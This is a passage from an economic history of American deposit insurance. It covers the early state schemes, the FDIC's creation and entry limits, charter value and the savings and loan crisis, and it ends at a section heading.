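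Calomiris and Jaremski applied the equation to 65,730 observations on 9,027 state banks and 1,925 national banks, taken every second year from 1900 to 1920. State records were patchy, so the bank-level data include only three of the insurance states (Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota). Iowa, Louisiana, Minnesota, Missouri and Montana serve as the comparison. To fill gaps, they estimated 4,447 of the observations from the years on either side.

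The method assumes that insured and uninsured banks would have grown in parallel if the laws had never passed. Calomiris and Jaremski found no significant difference in growth between the two groups of states from 1900 to 1908. This supports the assumption only weakly, because their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a difference of several percent a year.

Nebraska and South Dakota both passed deposit insurance laws in 1909 that did not take effect. Nebraska's scheme started in 1911 and South Dakota's in 1916, each after a further law. If some local condition had caused both the laws and the growth of state banks, the growth should have started around 1909. But state banks in the two states gained little on national banks after the inactive laws, and no more than state banks did elsewhere. The large gains came once the funds were operating. With only two states, this placebo test compares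 trends on a chart and is not a statistical test, but it weakens the most obvious alternative explanation.

### Deposits and loans

Insured banks grew at their neighbours' expense. The table gives the bank-level estimates, which Calomiris and Jaremski read as approximate percentages.

| | Deposits | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| All banks in insurance states (*a*) | −13.8% | −6.5% |
| State banks in the region (*c*) | −1.4% | +6.8% |
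| Effect of being insured (*b*) | +30.8% | +24.9% |
| Net change, insured state bank | +15.6% | +25.2% |
| Net change, national bank in an insurance state | −13.8% | −6.5% |

In states with deposit insurance, the average national bank lost about $23,000 of deposits and the average insured bank gained about $10,600. There were almost three state banks for every national bank, so the national banks' losses equalled roughly three-quarters of the insured banks' gains. Most of the new deposits therefore probably came from national banks. The effect was larger for small banks and for young ones that had not yet built a reputation.

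In the four states that adopted insurance early (Oklahoma, Texas, Kansas and Nebraska), total deposits grew 42 percent between 1908 and 1914, barely more than the 39 percent in nearby states without insurance. The gap opened during the First World War, when crop prices almost doubled. From 1914 to 1919, deposits grew 139 percent in the early-adopting states and 90 percent in the comparison states. These totals include national banks, and Oklahoma and Texas also had growing oil industries, so insurance cannot account for the whole gap. Deposits began shifting from national to state banks before the war. Between 1907 and 1912, state banks' deposits rose 31 percent relative to those of national banks in the early-adopting states and 2 percent in the comparison states.

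To see how much the effect of insurance depended on the war, Calomiris and Jaremski measured the rise in value of each county's 1910 crop mix. Most of the growth in insured banks' deposits and loans came in the counties whose crops had gained most. In a county with no gain, the estimated effect of insurance on deposits was 10.9 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Insurance seems to have mattered most where bankers had attractive but risky investments to make.

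### Cash and capital

Calomiris and Jaremski also examined how much cash and capital the banks held, because more lending does not by itself make a bank riskier. Insurance lowered cash by 3.5 percentage points of assets and capital by 2.6 points, compared with what the uninsured banks' behaviour would predict. The falls were again largest in counties where crop values had risen most.

Insured banks' capital ratios rose, but by less than those of other banks. Adding up *a*, *b* and *c* as for deposits gives a net rise of about 1 point for insured banks. National banks nearby raised their ratios by about 2 points, and the equation implies that an uninsured state bank would have raised its own by more than 3. Uninsured bankers seem to have responded to the boom by building up capital because their depositors could leave.

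The cash result is less secure than the capital result. In data that stop before the war, the effect on cash is only 0.4 points, while the effect on capital is still 2.2. The cash estimate grows mostly in later years, after the Federal Reserve began holding national banks' reserves and changed the reserve rules. Those changes may explain part of the gap between national and state banks.

Insurance had weaker effects in Kansas than in Nebraska and South Dakota, where it was compulsory. It raised deposits by 12 percent in Kansas, 21 percent in Nebraska and 35 percent in South Dakota, and had no measurable effect on cash in Kansas. One explanation is that strong banks in Kansas could decline to join, so weak members had fewer strong ones to subsidise them. However, the figures do not measure exactly the same thing, because Calomiris and Jaremski compared Kansas members only with other state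 banks in Kansas, but compared insured banks in the other two states with banks across the border as well.

### Why depositors moved

Uninsured banks had to look safe to attract savers. Using data on state banks alone, Calomiris and Jaremski tested whether a bank's condition predicted its deposit growth over the next two years. Among uninsured banks, a loan ratio 10 percentage points higher predicted about 2 percent less growth. An extra percentage point of assets in real estate, which was mostly property seized from defaulting borrowers, predicted 1.8 percent less. Neither measure predicted slower growth among insured banks. Savers kept depositing in insured banks that had lent heavily and foreclosed on borrowers.

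The results for capital fit this account less well. An extra point of capital predicted 4.4 percent more deposit growth at an uninsured bank and 3.6 percent more at an insured one. Insured depositors may still have considered capital. Or the link may have little to do with depositors' judgement, since a bank with a high capital ratio is often a new one with few deposits that is about to grow quickly.

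Calomiris and Jaremski think that insured banks attracted savers by paying higher interest, which the banks could afford because risky loans earned more. They had no data on interest rates to test this. Some evidence comes from North Dakota, where the commission running the insurance fund refused many claims from depositors at failed banks because their accounts had paid more than the legal maximum interest rate. At least some bankers there had evidently offered high interest to attract deposits.

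### Falling farm prices and the end of the funds

Farmers had borrowed during World War I to buy land and plant more of it. When crop prices collapsed after 1920, they had less income to repay those loans, and the land that secured the loans lost value. A bank with a single office in a wheat county had few other borrowers to make up the loss. Country banks failed through the 1920s in states with and without deposit insurance.

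The states had designed their insurance funds for occasional failures. The table uses Warburton's counts of failed member banks that left claims on a fund. The last column compares the insured deposits in those banks with the largest total that the state's fund ever insured.

| State | Failed banks with claims on the fund | Their insured deposits, $ million | Share of peak insured deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
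| Oklahoma | 139 | 25.1 | 13% |
| Kansas | 119 | 21.2 | 10% |
| Texas | 138 | 25.5 | 8% |
| Nebraska | 317 | 61.8 | 22% |
| Mississippi | 64 | 14.8 | 8% |
| South Dakota | 242 | 48.4 | 26% |
| North Dakota | 340 | 24.3 | 19% |
| Washington | 1 | 8.5 | 11% |

These are claims rather than final losses, because liquidators recovered part of the money by selling the failed banks' assets. The claims still far exceeded what the funds could pay. South Dakota had aimed for a fund of 1.5 percent of insured deposits but faced claims on about 26 percent of them. Washington's scheme ended in the year of its only bank failure. State law capped special assessments at half a percent of insured deposits a year, or about $400,000, so member banks would have needed some 20 years to cover the $8.5 million in claims.

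Where a fund ran short, officials typically gave depositors certificates that paid interest and promised repayment from future assessments. This shifted the cost to the surviving banks in the middle of a farm depression. A strong bank could avoid the assessments by taking a national charter, which left fewer banks to pay and gave the others more reason to leave. In the eight insurance states, 264 state banks switched to national charters between 1920 and 1929, or 5.5 percent of the total, compared with 0.7 percent in neighbouring states. Banks that switched had roughly twice the capital of those that stayed.

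Calomiris and Jaremski treat this flight to national charters as a major blow to the funds. It was in some states, but Oklahoma and Texas account for 195 of the 264 switches. The funds in Nebraska and the two Dakotas, where failures did the most damage relative to the size of the fund, collapsed even though only 0.5 to 1.4 percent of state banks there switched.

The insured banks' wartime gains had disappeared by 1922. Calomiris and Jaremski's state-level estimates suggest that from 1926 these banks' deposits were lower, relative to those of other banks, than they would have been without insurance. The guarantee gave depositors little reason not to run in these years because the funds behind it were nearly empty. Texas was the only state with deposit insurance whose depositors lost nothing.

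### Did insurance cause the failures?

The bank-level data in *Stealing Deposits* end in 1920, before most of the failures, so they show that insured banks took more risk but not that they failed because of it. To link the risk to failure, Calomiris and Jaremski rely on other studies, several of them by the economist David Wheelock and his co-authors. Wheelock and Paul Wilson found that insured state banks in Kansas failed much more often than uninsured ones. Linda Hooks and Kenneth Robinson reported that insured banks in Texas also failed at a higher rate. Wheelock and Subal Kumbhakar found that insured banks kept their risky mix of assets even as banks around them failed. Lee Alston, Wayne Grove and Wheelock found that the farm downturn closed more rural banks in states with insurance.

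Moral hazard is hard to measure in Kansas because banks chose whether to join the state's deposit insurance system. A banker who knew his loans were shaky had more reason to buy cheap insurance than one who expected never to need it. In 1908 the state banks that stayed out already had more capital than those that joined, 25.1 percent of assets against 22.5 percent, so members could have failed more often even if insurance had changed nobody's behaviour. By 1920 the gap had widened to 4 points. This is consistent with moral hazard, but weak banks joining later would have had the same effect.

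Kansas also had a private deposit insurance company from 1909 to 1922, and some national banks joined it. Davison and Ramirez (2021, *Kansas' Experiment with Private Deposit Insurance*) found that membership did not change a bank's chance of failing, although smaller national banks that joined took more risk. Other studies therefore count some privately insured national banks as uninsured, which would make their estimates of the state scheme's effect somewhat too small.

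The main challenge to the moral hazard account is Aldunate's *Deposit insurance, bank risk-taking, and failures* (2019), which studied the introduction of insurance in all eight states using a triple difference much like that of Calomiris and Jaremski. Aldunate also found that insured banks' deposits grew faster, but he found no overall effect on failure rates or risk-taking, and insured banks' funding costs fell. The lower costs are hard to reconcile with the idea that banks won deposits by paying more for them, though a small bank that had struggled to borrow could have offered savers better terms and still reduced its total funding costs. Savers also moved from demand deposits, which they could withdraw at any time, to time deposits, which Aldunate regards as riskier for the bank. He reported that small and large banks reacted differently, so opposite changes may have offset each other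 in the average.

Calomiris and Jaremski replied to an earlier draft by Aldunate, from 2015, that compared three pairs of states (Nebraska with Colorado, South Dakota with Minnesota, and Mississippi with Alabama) in one year before insurance and one year after. They argued that the small sample could have biased his results, and that most of his years with insurance fell in the wartime boom, which makes it hard to separate the effect of insurance from the general growth of state banks. The 2019 *Journal of Finance* version of *Stealing Deposits* repeats the reply.

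The point about timing has some merit. In Calomiris and Jaremski's estimates, insured banks' deposits were already about 16 percent higher in the first two-year period after a scheme began, while the effect on capital grew from 1.2 points to 3.8 by the third period. A study that looked only one year ahead would therefore detect the new deposits but miss much of the extra risk. The point about sample size is weaker, because Calomiris and Jaremski's bank-level results also rest on three insurance states, two of them the same as Aldunate's, and Aldunate's published article covers all eight.

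Chung and Richardson (2006), in *Deposit Insurance during the 1920s*, found that insurance reduced failures from runs and increased failures from bad management by about the same amount, so the total changed little. The exception was each scheme's next-to-last year, when failures rose to a level that the fund could not survive. If they are right, Aldunate's finding of no overall effect on failures does not rule out moral hazard, because the drop in runs could have hidden it until the funds lost credibility.

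The evidence that insurance moved deposits to insured banks is strong, since researchers who disagree about much else agree on it. There is good evidence that those banks then took more risk during the boom years and in counties where crop prices had soared. It is much less certain how many of the bank failures of the 1920s were caused by insurance. Warburton thought that lax supervision had worsened the collapse in Oklahoma but that the main cause was the fall in farm values. When Congress took up federal deposit insurance in 1933, most bankers opposed it, and many cited the experience of these eight states.

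## Federal insurance with restricted entry, 1933 to the 1970s

### The collapse of 1930 to 1933

Roughly 9,000 banks failed in the Great Depression, the largest wave in American history, according to *Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026). In the 1920s, closings had been concentrated first in farm country and then in the South Atlantic states, after Florida's land prices collapsed. From 1930 they spread beyond these regions. The failure of the Bank of United States in New York in December 1930 did the most to undermine confidence, according to Christine Bradley's history of deposit insurance coverage (FDIC, 2000). It was the largest commercial bank to fail in the country up to then, and its name led many people to think it belonged to the government.

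Many savers left the banks altogether. Some hid their savings in cash, which totaled almost half a billion dollars by November 1931. Others turned to the Postal Savings System, which the federal government ran through post offices. Its time deposits grew by nearly 400 percent between March 1929 and the end of 1931, while bank deposits fell by almost 20 percent.

In early 1932 a new federal agency, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, began lending to banks, and about 4,000 of them borrowed in the first four months. In January 1933 the House of Representatives made the agency publish the borrowers' names. Depositors assumed any bank on the list was about to fail and ran even on banks that had recovered. By March 4, when Franklin Roosevelt took office, all 48 states had closed their banks or restricted withdrawals.

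Roosevelt closed every bank in the country from March 7 and promised to reopen only the sound ones. Of the 17,032 banks that suspended business that day, 12,817 had licences to reopen by March 12. The roughly 4,200 without licences probably account for much of the very high failure count for 1933, although only 1,105 of the 17,032 had gone into liquidation by the end of the year. Savers returned $600 million of cash to the banks by the end of March.

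Savers were relying on the president's word, and Bradley points out that once he had given it, the government had to stand behind every bank it had reopened. This implicit guarantee ended the panic more than nine months before federal deposit insurance began.

### The FDIC and its first limits

In the 57 years before the Banking Act of June 1933, Congress considered at least 149 bills for federal deposit insurance and passed none. Roosevelt also opposed the idea, and the American Bankers Association said it would reward inept bankers. Under public pressure, Congress included deposit insurance in the act, which created the FDIC.

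Senator Arthur Vandenberg got the measure through by limiting its coverage. His temporary plan, which started on January 1, 1934, insured up to $2,500 per depositor, the most anyone could hold in a postal savings account. Nearly 97 percent of depositors in national banks had less than that, and the few with more still had a reason to choose their bank carefully. A more generous permanent plan was due to follow, covering all of the first $10,000, 75 percent of the next $40,000 and half of anything above that, but it never took effect. The FDIC itself argued against it because it would have added $30 billion to the agency's liabilities for the benefit of one depositor in a hundred.

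The Treasury and the Federal Reserve Banks gave the FDIC about $289 million to start with, so, unlike many of the states, it did not have to wait for premiums to build up a fund. From 1935 each insured bank paid one-twelfth of 1 percent of its total deposits a year, whatever its risk. Leo Crowley, the FDIC's chairman, told Congress that this would not build a large enough reserve, but that banks were earning too little to pay more. In the worked example, a flat premium does not change the owners' choice between the safe and the risky book.

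| Year | Limit per depositor | Main reasons given at the time |
|---|---|---|
| January 1934 | $2,500 | to match postal savings and keep premiums low |
| Mid-1934 | $5,000 | to show commitment to the scheme; permanent from 1935 |
| 1950 | $10,000 | wholesale prices had more than doubled; to help small banks |
| 1966 | $15,000 | savings and loan associations were losing deposits |
| 1969 | $20,000 | the same |
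| 1974 | $40,000 | inflation, a large bank failure, and thrifts' loss of deposits |

Congress first raised the limit in the 1930s to stop people from hoarding cash, but by 1966 it was using the guarantee to draw savings into the institutions that financed housing. The limit went from $5,000 in 1934 to $40,000 in 1974, while consumer prices rose a little less than fourfold, so its purchasing power roughly doubled before the much larger increase of 1980.

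### Were the failed banks solvent?

Deposit insurance can stop a run on a sound bank, but it cannot make bad loans good. How many of the Depression's bank failures it could have prevented depends on how many of the failed banks had been sound. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued in 1963 that many of the failures were runs on solvent banks that could not raise cash in time, and Friedman later called the Bank of United States a "perfectly good bank". Other historians have since disputed that example. The bank had grown very fast in the 1920s and lent heavily on real estate and to its own insiders, and examiners knew of its troubles well before it closed.

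The most extensive test is *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025), which uses balance sheets for more than 37,000 banks between 1863 and 2024, of which 5,120 failed. For the years before the FDIC, the study has consistent records only for national banks, so it omits the smaller and more numerous state banks.

Before deposit insurance, bank failures could be predicted from the banks' accounts, which would not have been possible if runs had struck sound banks at random. Two useful predictors were the share of a bank's equity that came from retained profits and its reliance on expensive borrowing in place of deposits. In a typical three-year period, 2.5 percent of national banks failed, but the rate was 27 percent among banks in the worst 5 percent on both measures. A forecast that also used growth and the state of the economy would have caught about two-thirds of the failures a year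 ahead, while wrongly flagging one surviving bank in ten. Correia and colleagues found that failures with runs, which they defined as a fall in deposits of more than 7.5 percent between the last financial statement and the closure, were about as predictable as the rest.

Predictability rules out random runs as the usual cause, but a weak bank may still have been solvent until its depositors left. To check this, the three economists turned to the records of receivers, the officials who wound up failed banks. Let *R* be the share of a bank's book assets that the receiver collected, and *L* its debts as a share of those assets. Closing a bank may itself destroy value, since a stranger may be worse at collecting a loan than the banker who made it, so let *d* be the share of value lost that way. Let *v* be the worth of the bank's future business, also as a share of assets. The bank would have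 been solvent without the run if

*R* × (1 + *v*) / (1 − *d*) ≥ *L*.

Receivers collected 52 percent of book assets on average. A bank with that recovery rate and debts equal to 85 percent of its book assets would have been insolvent with or without a run. Even if closure destroyed a tenth of the assets' value and the bank's future business was worth another tenth, the assets and future business together would have been worth only about 64 percent of book assets before closure.

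When Correia and colleagues set both *d* and *v* to zero, fewer than 8 percent of the failures before the FDIC involved a run on a solvent bank. The share rises to 13 percent with both at 5 percent and to 22 percent with both at 10 percent. Nobody can observe either value directly, but the researchers think large values are unlikely, because receivers needed a court's permission to sell assets and often held them for years to avoid poor prices. With both at 20 percent, only 31 percent of the failed banks count as insolvent regardless of a run, though many of the others never had a run.

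At the time, examiners at the Comptroller's office gave a cause for more than 2,000 national bank failures and attributed fewer than 20 to runs or a shortage of cash. But these classifications are missing for 1932 and 1933, according to Liberty Street Economics (2024), a research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

Insolvency explains bank failures in the Depression less well than in other periods. National banks that failed between 1929 and the bank holiday lost 21 percent of their deposits just before closing, compared with 14 percent for all failures from 1880 to 1934. More banks failed in 1930–33 than would have been predicted from their earlier financial statements. Gary Richardson's 2007 study of Federal Reserve records, as summarised in a review by Correia and colleagues, also suggests that a shortage of cash mattered more in those years than in most others, though losses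 on assets still mattered most.

A test of individual banks also takes the value of each bank's assets as given. Friedman and Schwartz argued that the runs themselves lowered this value, because banks desperate for cash sold bonds and drove down the price of the bonds that other banks held. Runs on some banks could therefore make others insolvent on their books. Low recovery rates cannot settle this part of the dispute, because they would be expected under both accounts.

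### What insurance changed

Deposit insurance changed how depositors behaved. A quarter of the banks that failed between 1880 and 1934 lost more than a fifth of their deposits just before closing. Between 1993 and 2024 only 3 percent did, and the average failed bank lost about 2.5 percent of its deposits. Correia and colleagues also found that in the modern data, insured deposits flow into banks during the five years before they fail. Critics of insurance had predicted this weakening of market discipline.

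But that discipline had never been very strict. Depositors in failed national banks lost about a third of their money on average, and the warning signs were in the banks' published accounts. Depositors who weighed that risk properly would have demanded at least 5 percentage points of extra interest a year from between a fifth and a half of the banks that later failed. Almost no national bank in a 1929 sample paid rates that high. Evidently, few depositors were as alert as those in the worked example, who ask for 112 from a risky bank.

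If most failed banks were insolvent anyway, stopping runs cannot be the only reason failures became so rare after 1934. Weak banks had also been cleared out in 1933, and Congress had changed the rules under which the survivors competed.

### A test of need for new banks

The Banking Act of 1935 required the FDIC, before insuring a new state bank, to consider the bank's financial condition, the adequacy of its capital, its earnings prospects, the character of its management, the needs of the community, and whether its powers were consistent with the law's purposes. For a national bank, the Comptroller had to certify that he had considered the same factors. Founders with ample money and good records could now be turned down because their town already had enough banks. Before free banking, state legislators had considered local need in much the same way when deciding whether to grant a charter.

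The test also weakened the competition between state and federal chartering that had helped produce 30,000 banks. A lenient state could still grant a charter, but few savers would choose an uninsured bank when an insured one was nearby. In practice, the FDIC could block most new banks by refusing to insure them.

Congress also restricted competition for deposits. The 1933 act banned interest on demand deposits at banks in the Federal Reserve System and let the Federal Reserve cap the rates they paid on time deposits. Congress expected banks to save more than enough on interest to pay their insurance premiums. It also wanted to stop big-city banks from bidding deposits away from small towns. Savings and loan associations had no such cap until 1966, and theirs was slightly higher than the banks' to make up for the services they were not allowed to offer.

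In an influential 1965 study, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the entry restrictions had cut the founding of banks by roughly half. He related the number of new banks before and after 1935 to the conditions that should attract founders, chiefly the profitability of banking. He then measured how far openings after 1935 fell short of the number those conditions predicted.

The method attributes to the law the effects of any other lasting change in the mid-1930s that the equation doesn't account for. For example, memories of the Depression probably put off some founders and investors whom regulators would have approved. There is also a bias in the other direction. If limits on entry kept bank profits high, and high profits attract applicants, then more people wanted to start banks than would have in an open market.

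The chartering record of James Saxon, Comptroller of the Currency from 1961 to 1966, gave the estimate some support. Saxon thought the need test mostly protected existing banks, and his office granted several hundred new national charters in a few years, many times the pace of the 1950s. Founders had evidently been waiting for easier entry. State regulators and established bankers complained, and their case grew stronger when San Francisco National Bank, which had opened in 1962, failed in early 1965. Saxon's successor was much more sparing with charters. The episode was too short, and the new banks too small a part of the industry, to show what thirty years of open entry under federal insurance would have done.

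### The quiet decades

By the FDIC's count, 370 insured banks failed between 1934 and 1941, about 46 a year, and most of them were small. Failures then fell to an average of about three a year from 1946 to 1959 and between four and five a year in the 1960s, out of more than 13,000 insured banks. When seven failed in 1964, more than in any year since 1942, some members of Congress thought depositors were losing confidence.

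The guarantee was also broader in practice than the limit implied. From the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, the FDIC generally arranged for a healthy bank to take over all of a failing bank's deposits, so people with more than the insured amount also lost nothing. As of 1950, no insured bank had gone into receivership since 1944. For about thirty years there was little sign of gambling or failures, though the theory of moral hazard predicts both when protection is this wide and premiums don't depend on risk.

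### Charter value

Owners who expect their bank to earn good profits for years have something to lose that does not appear on its balance sheet. Suppose that in the worked example, where the bank has deposits of 96 and capital of 4, the charter is worth *V* to the owners if the bank survives and nothing if it fails. The safe book always preserves the charter, so its value to them rises from 8 to 8 + *V*. The risky book preserves it only half the time, so its value rises from 12 to 12 + *V*/2. They prefer the safe book when

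8 + *V* > 12 + *V*/2, that is, when *V* > 8.

Capital deters risk-taking in the same way as charter value. If the owners supply *K* of the funding, the safe book is worth 4 + *K* + *V* to them and the risky one 10 + *K*/2 + *V*/2, so they choose safety when *K* + *V* exceeds 12. The owners of a bank with capital of 4 and a charter worth 10 therefore choose the safe book. If competition cuts the charter's value to 4, they prefer the risky book, although their capital, premium and depositors are unchanged. A regulator would have to double the capital requirement to 8 to bring the total back to 12. Deterring a larger gamble takes a more valuable charter. If the risky book returns 100 plus or minus *s*, the owners of a bank with capital of 4 choose safety only while *V* exceeds *s* − 12.

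The restraint weakens as a bank approaches failure. If it owes 104 against assets of 100, then *K* is −4 and its owners would stay cautious only if the charter were worth more than 16. The charter is unlikely to be worth that much to owners who expect to lose it soon.

Limits on entry and on deposit interest both raise *V*. Suppose the interest cap lets the bank pay 1 percentage point less on its 96 of deposits than it would in open competition, saving it 0.96 a year. If the saving lasts forever and investors discount future income at 8 percent, it is worth 12 today. The actual gain was smaller because banks that could not compete on interest spent money competing through free services and convenient offices.

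These protections shielded banks only from competition with other banks. When market interest rates rose above the caps in 1966, households bought securities instead of depositing their money, and the flow of money through banks and thrifts fell by more than a third that year, to $20.3 billion, according to the FDIC's history. The same happened in 1969, when banks' large certificates of deposit shrank by about $12 billion, and thrifts were squeezed again in 1974. Bank charters were already losing value before Congress removed the caps.

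### Keeley's evidence

In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Michael Keeley (1990) used charter value to explain why flat-rate deposit insurance seemed to work for half a century and then went wrong in the early 1980s. He tested whether growing competition had made charters less valuable, and whether banks had responded by holding less capital and riskier assets. The working paper version describes a sample of 85 large banking firms from 1970 to 1986.

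He measured market power by comparing what investors thought a bank was worth with what its accounts recorded. His ratio is the market value of the bank's shares plus its liabilities, divided by the book value of its assets. If investors pay 14 for the shares of the bank in the example, the ratio is (96 + 14)/100 = 1.10. If they pay only 4, the book value of its capital, the ratio is 1, which suggests that the charter adds nothing.

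Banks with higher ratios had more capital relative to assets, both measured at market value. They also paid less on certificates of deposit above the insurance limit, whose holders could lose money and so had a reason to judge risk. Keeley concluded that banks whose charters had lost value took more risk at the insurer's expense. *Sources of Bank Charter Values* dates the competition that reduced charter values to the 1960s, before most of the legal changes.

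The link between the ratio and capital is partly built in, because a rise in the share price increases both. Loan losses not yet recorded in the accounts could also produce the whole pattern, since they would lower the share price, reduce capital at market value and make uninsured lenders nervous, even if the owners had never changed their strategy. The insurance subsidy, however, raises the ratio when a bank takes more risk. In the example without any charter value, the insured bank's shares are worth 8 with the safe book and 12 with the risky one, which raises the ratio from 1.04 to 1.08. Keeley found that riskier banks had lower ratios despite this effect, which supports his explanation.

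Jones, Miller and Yeager (2011), in *Charter value, Tobin's Q and bank risk during the subprime financial crisis*, raised a different problem with the ratio, which economists call Tobin's q. It rose sharply in the 1990s even though states and Congress kept removing barriers to competition. They concluded that the ratio is a poor measure of charter value but can still rank banks by it. This criticism weakens Keeley's comparisons between banks less than it weakens any claim about how far charter values fell over time.

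### Was it only a steady economy?

The postwar economy may have kept banks safe regardless of the rules. Recessions between the late 1940s and the early 1970s were short, and Correia and colleagues found that in the decades before the Depression, national banks failed more often after three years of weak growth. Banks also came out of the Second World War with more than half their assets in United States government bonds, which could lose value but would not default. Banks took many years to replace those bonds with loans, so even recklessly run banks had a cushion against losses in the meantime.

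The timing of the change does not settle the question either, because it fits both explanations. Charter values were falling in the 1970s, but inflation also jumped in 1973 and 1974, interest rates reached record highs and a recession followed. Franklin National Bank, which failed in 1974 and was the largest American bank to fail up to then, had lent to poor credit risks with borrowed money and lost heavily on foreign exchange.

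Keeley compared banks in the same year, so the national economy doesn't explain why those with more valuable charters were safer. But his sample begins in 1970, when most of the calm period was over. Regional slumps could also have skewed his results, since a bank in a declining area would have had a low share price and bad loans even if its owners were as cautious as ever.

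## The savings and loan crisis: what happened and what it cost

Savings and loan associations, the largest group of thrifts, had their own regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board. The Bank Board also controlled the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), which had insured the associations' deposits since 1934. In 1980 the FSLIC covered about 4,000 thrifts with $604 billion of assets. By the end of 1986 it was insolvent, and taxpayers eventually paid about $124 billion to honour its promise to depositors.

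### Long mortgages and short deposits

Federal rules steered thrifts into fixed-rate home mortgages that ran for decades, and barred adjustable-rate mortgages until 1981. Thrifts funded these loans with savings that customers could withdraw at short notice. Suppose a thrift has lent 100 at 8 percent and owes depositors 95, on which it pays 5.5 percent. It collects 8 a year and pays out about 5.2. If it has to pay 10 percent to keep its depositors, it pays out 9.5. Its old loans still bring in only 8, however high new mortgage rates go, so it loses 1.5 a year before paying its staff.

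In October 1979 the Federal Reserve began restricting the growth of the money supply to bring down inflation, and interest rates rose sharply. The yield on three-month Treasury bills reached 16.3 percent in May 1981. That year the average rate on thrifts' mortgages was one percentage point below their average cost of funds, according to the banking consultant Bert Ely in *Savings and Loan Crisis*. The industry lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982.

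The mortgages also lost value, as older bonds do when yields rise, and this drop was much larger than the yearly losses. Ely estimated that with mortgages counted at market value, thrifts' combined net worth by mid-1982 was minus $100 billion, or 15 percent of what they owed. Thrifts still reported a little capital because they recorded mortgages at face value.

Many thrifts were insolvent at market value before Congress changed any rules. DeGennaro and Thomson (1992), in *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts*, found that 996 thrifts, a quarter of the industry, fell short of the capital standard at the end of 1979. They estimated that only 55 of the 952 they could study had positive net worth at that December's interest rates.

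### The laws of 1980 and 1982

The Depository Institutions Deregulation and Monetary Control Act of 1980 began removing the caps on deposit interest so thrifts could compete for savings with money market funds. It raised the insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account. It also let federally chartered thrifts put up to 20 percent of their assets into consumer loans and corporate bonds, and gave them more freedom to lend for buying and developing land. In 1982 the Garn–St Germain Act let thrifts offer new types of deposit and make more commercial loans. It also removed the legal limit on loan size relative to property value, so a thrift could lend a developer the full appraised value of a project.

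Congress hoped that riskier loans with higher yields would make up for the losses on old mortgages. But every thrift still paid the same premium for deposit insurance, however it used its new powers.

Writers disagree about whether the $100,000 limit made the crisis worse. A national commission concluded in 1993 that it did. Ely thinks it mattered little, because a saver with $200,000 could have insured all of it under the old limit by using five thrifts instead of two. Deposit brokers, who split large sums among many institutions, made this easy, though the higher limit saved them some trouble.

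Some states loosened their thrift rules further than Congress had. California's state-chartered thrifts held $82 billion of assets in 1980 and less than $30 billion in 1982, after many of the largest had switched to federal charters. The legislature responded by letting state-chartered thrifts invest in real estate without limit from January 1983. Texas and Florida also had very permissive rules. States had competed similarly for bank charters around 1900, but by the 1980s the FSLIC insured most state-chartered thrifts. A state that loosened its rules could keep the fees and influence that came with chartering, while the FSLIC bore the losses.

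### Capital on paper

The Bank Board lowered the capital requirement from 5 percent of insured deposits to 4 percent in November 1980 and 3 percent in January 1982. Two older rules reduced the requirement further for new and fast-growing thrifts. A new thrift had 20 years to reach the full requirement, so at first it needed a twentieth of 3 percent, or 0.15 percent. At that rate, $2 million of capital could support $1.3 billion of assets. Thrifts could also calculate the requirement on their average deposits over five years. If a thrift had deposits of $10 million for four years and $100 million in the fifth, its average would be $28 million, and it would need $840,000 of capital instead of $3 million.

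In April 1982 the Bank Board dropped its rule that a federally chartered stock thrift must have at least 400 shareholders, none holding more than 10 percent. A single developer could now own such a thrift and contribute land instead of cash as capital.

The Bank Board also changed the accounting rules, most importantly for goodwill, which is the amount a buyer pays for a firm, including the debts it takes on, beyond the value of the firm's assets. The FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking* gives an example. A failing thrift holds a $100,000 mortgage at 8 percent, now worth $80,000, and owes its depositors $100,000. A healthy thrift takes it over without paying anything. The buyer is $20,000 short but records the shortfall as an asset called goodwill.

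The buyer then writes off the goodwill gradually as an expense. It also records the $20,000 discount on the mortgage as income over about ten years, since the borrower still owes the full $100,000. Until mid-1982 the buyer had to write off the goodwill over ten years too, so each year's $2,000 of income cancelled $2,000 of expense. The new rule allowed up to 40 years, which could cut the expense to $500 a year. At that rate, the merger added $1,500 a year to reported profit for the first ten years without bringing in any extra money.

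This let the Bank Board arrange mergers for failing thrifts without paying the buyers in full for the losses they took on. Between 1980 and 1982 it arranged 259 of these mergers, more than twice the number of thrifts that officially failed. Goodwill on thrifts' books rose from $7.9 billion in June 1982 to $22 billion at the end of 1983, when it made up about two-thirds of the capital the industry reported under the Bank Board's rules.

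The new rules also weakened the Bank Board's power to act, because it based enforcement on regulatory capital. At the end of 1984, 71 thrifts were insolvent under its rules, but 695 were insolvent if goodwill and other intangible assets were excluded.

### Why the regulators waited

Leaving these thrifts open was forbearance on a very large scale, and the main reason for it was a lack of money. At the end of 1982 there were 415 thrifts, with $220 billion of assets, whose tangible capital was negative. The national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion. The FSLIC had $6.3 billion. It had also had only 34 employees in 1980, when the FDIC had more than 3,500, according to Hundtofte (2017), in *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?*

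The Reagan administration opposed spending public money on the problem and did not want to alarm savers by closing hundreds of thrifts. Some officials argued that the losses existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell. DeGennaro and Thomson add a less generous explanation from the economist Edward Kane, that regulators and politicians who delayed could hope to be out of office by the time the losses had to be paid for.

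Interest rates fell from mid-1982, and the industry as a whole made a profit in each of the next four years. But homeowners with high-rate mortgages could refinance, so thrifts gained less from falling rates than they had lost from rising ones. Even with lower rates, many of the weakest thrifts did not recover. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, followed 222 thrifts that were insolvent under standard accounting rules at the end of 1982. By September 1986, 65 were solvent again, 80 were still open and insolvent, and 77 had merged, closed or needed help from the FSLIC.

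The FDIC also used forbearance with the mutual savings banks, a smaller group of thrifts that it insured and that had the same mismatch between mortgages and deposits. It let some of them operate with too little capital, but it restricted their growth and had the money to close the worst. Their later failures cost far less than those of the savings and loans. The two groups differed in size and location, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the damage came from what insolvent thrifts were free to do while they stayed open.

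### Why an insolvent thrift gambles

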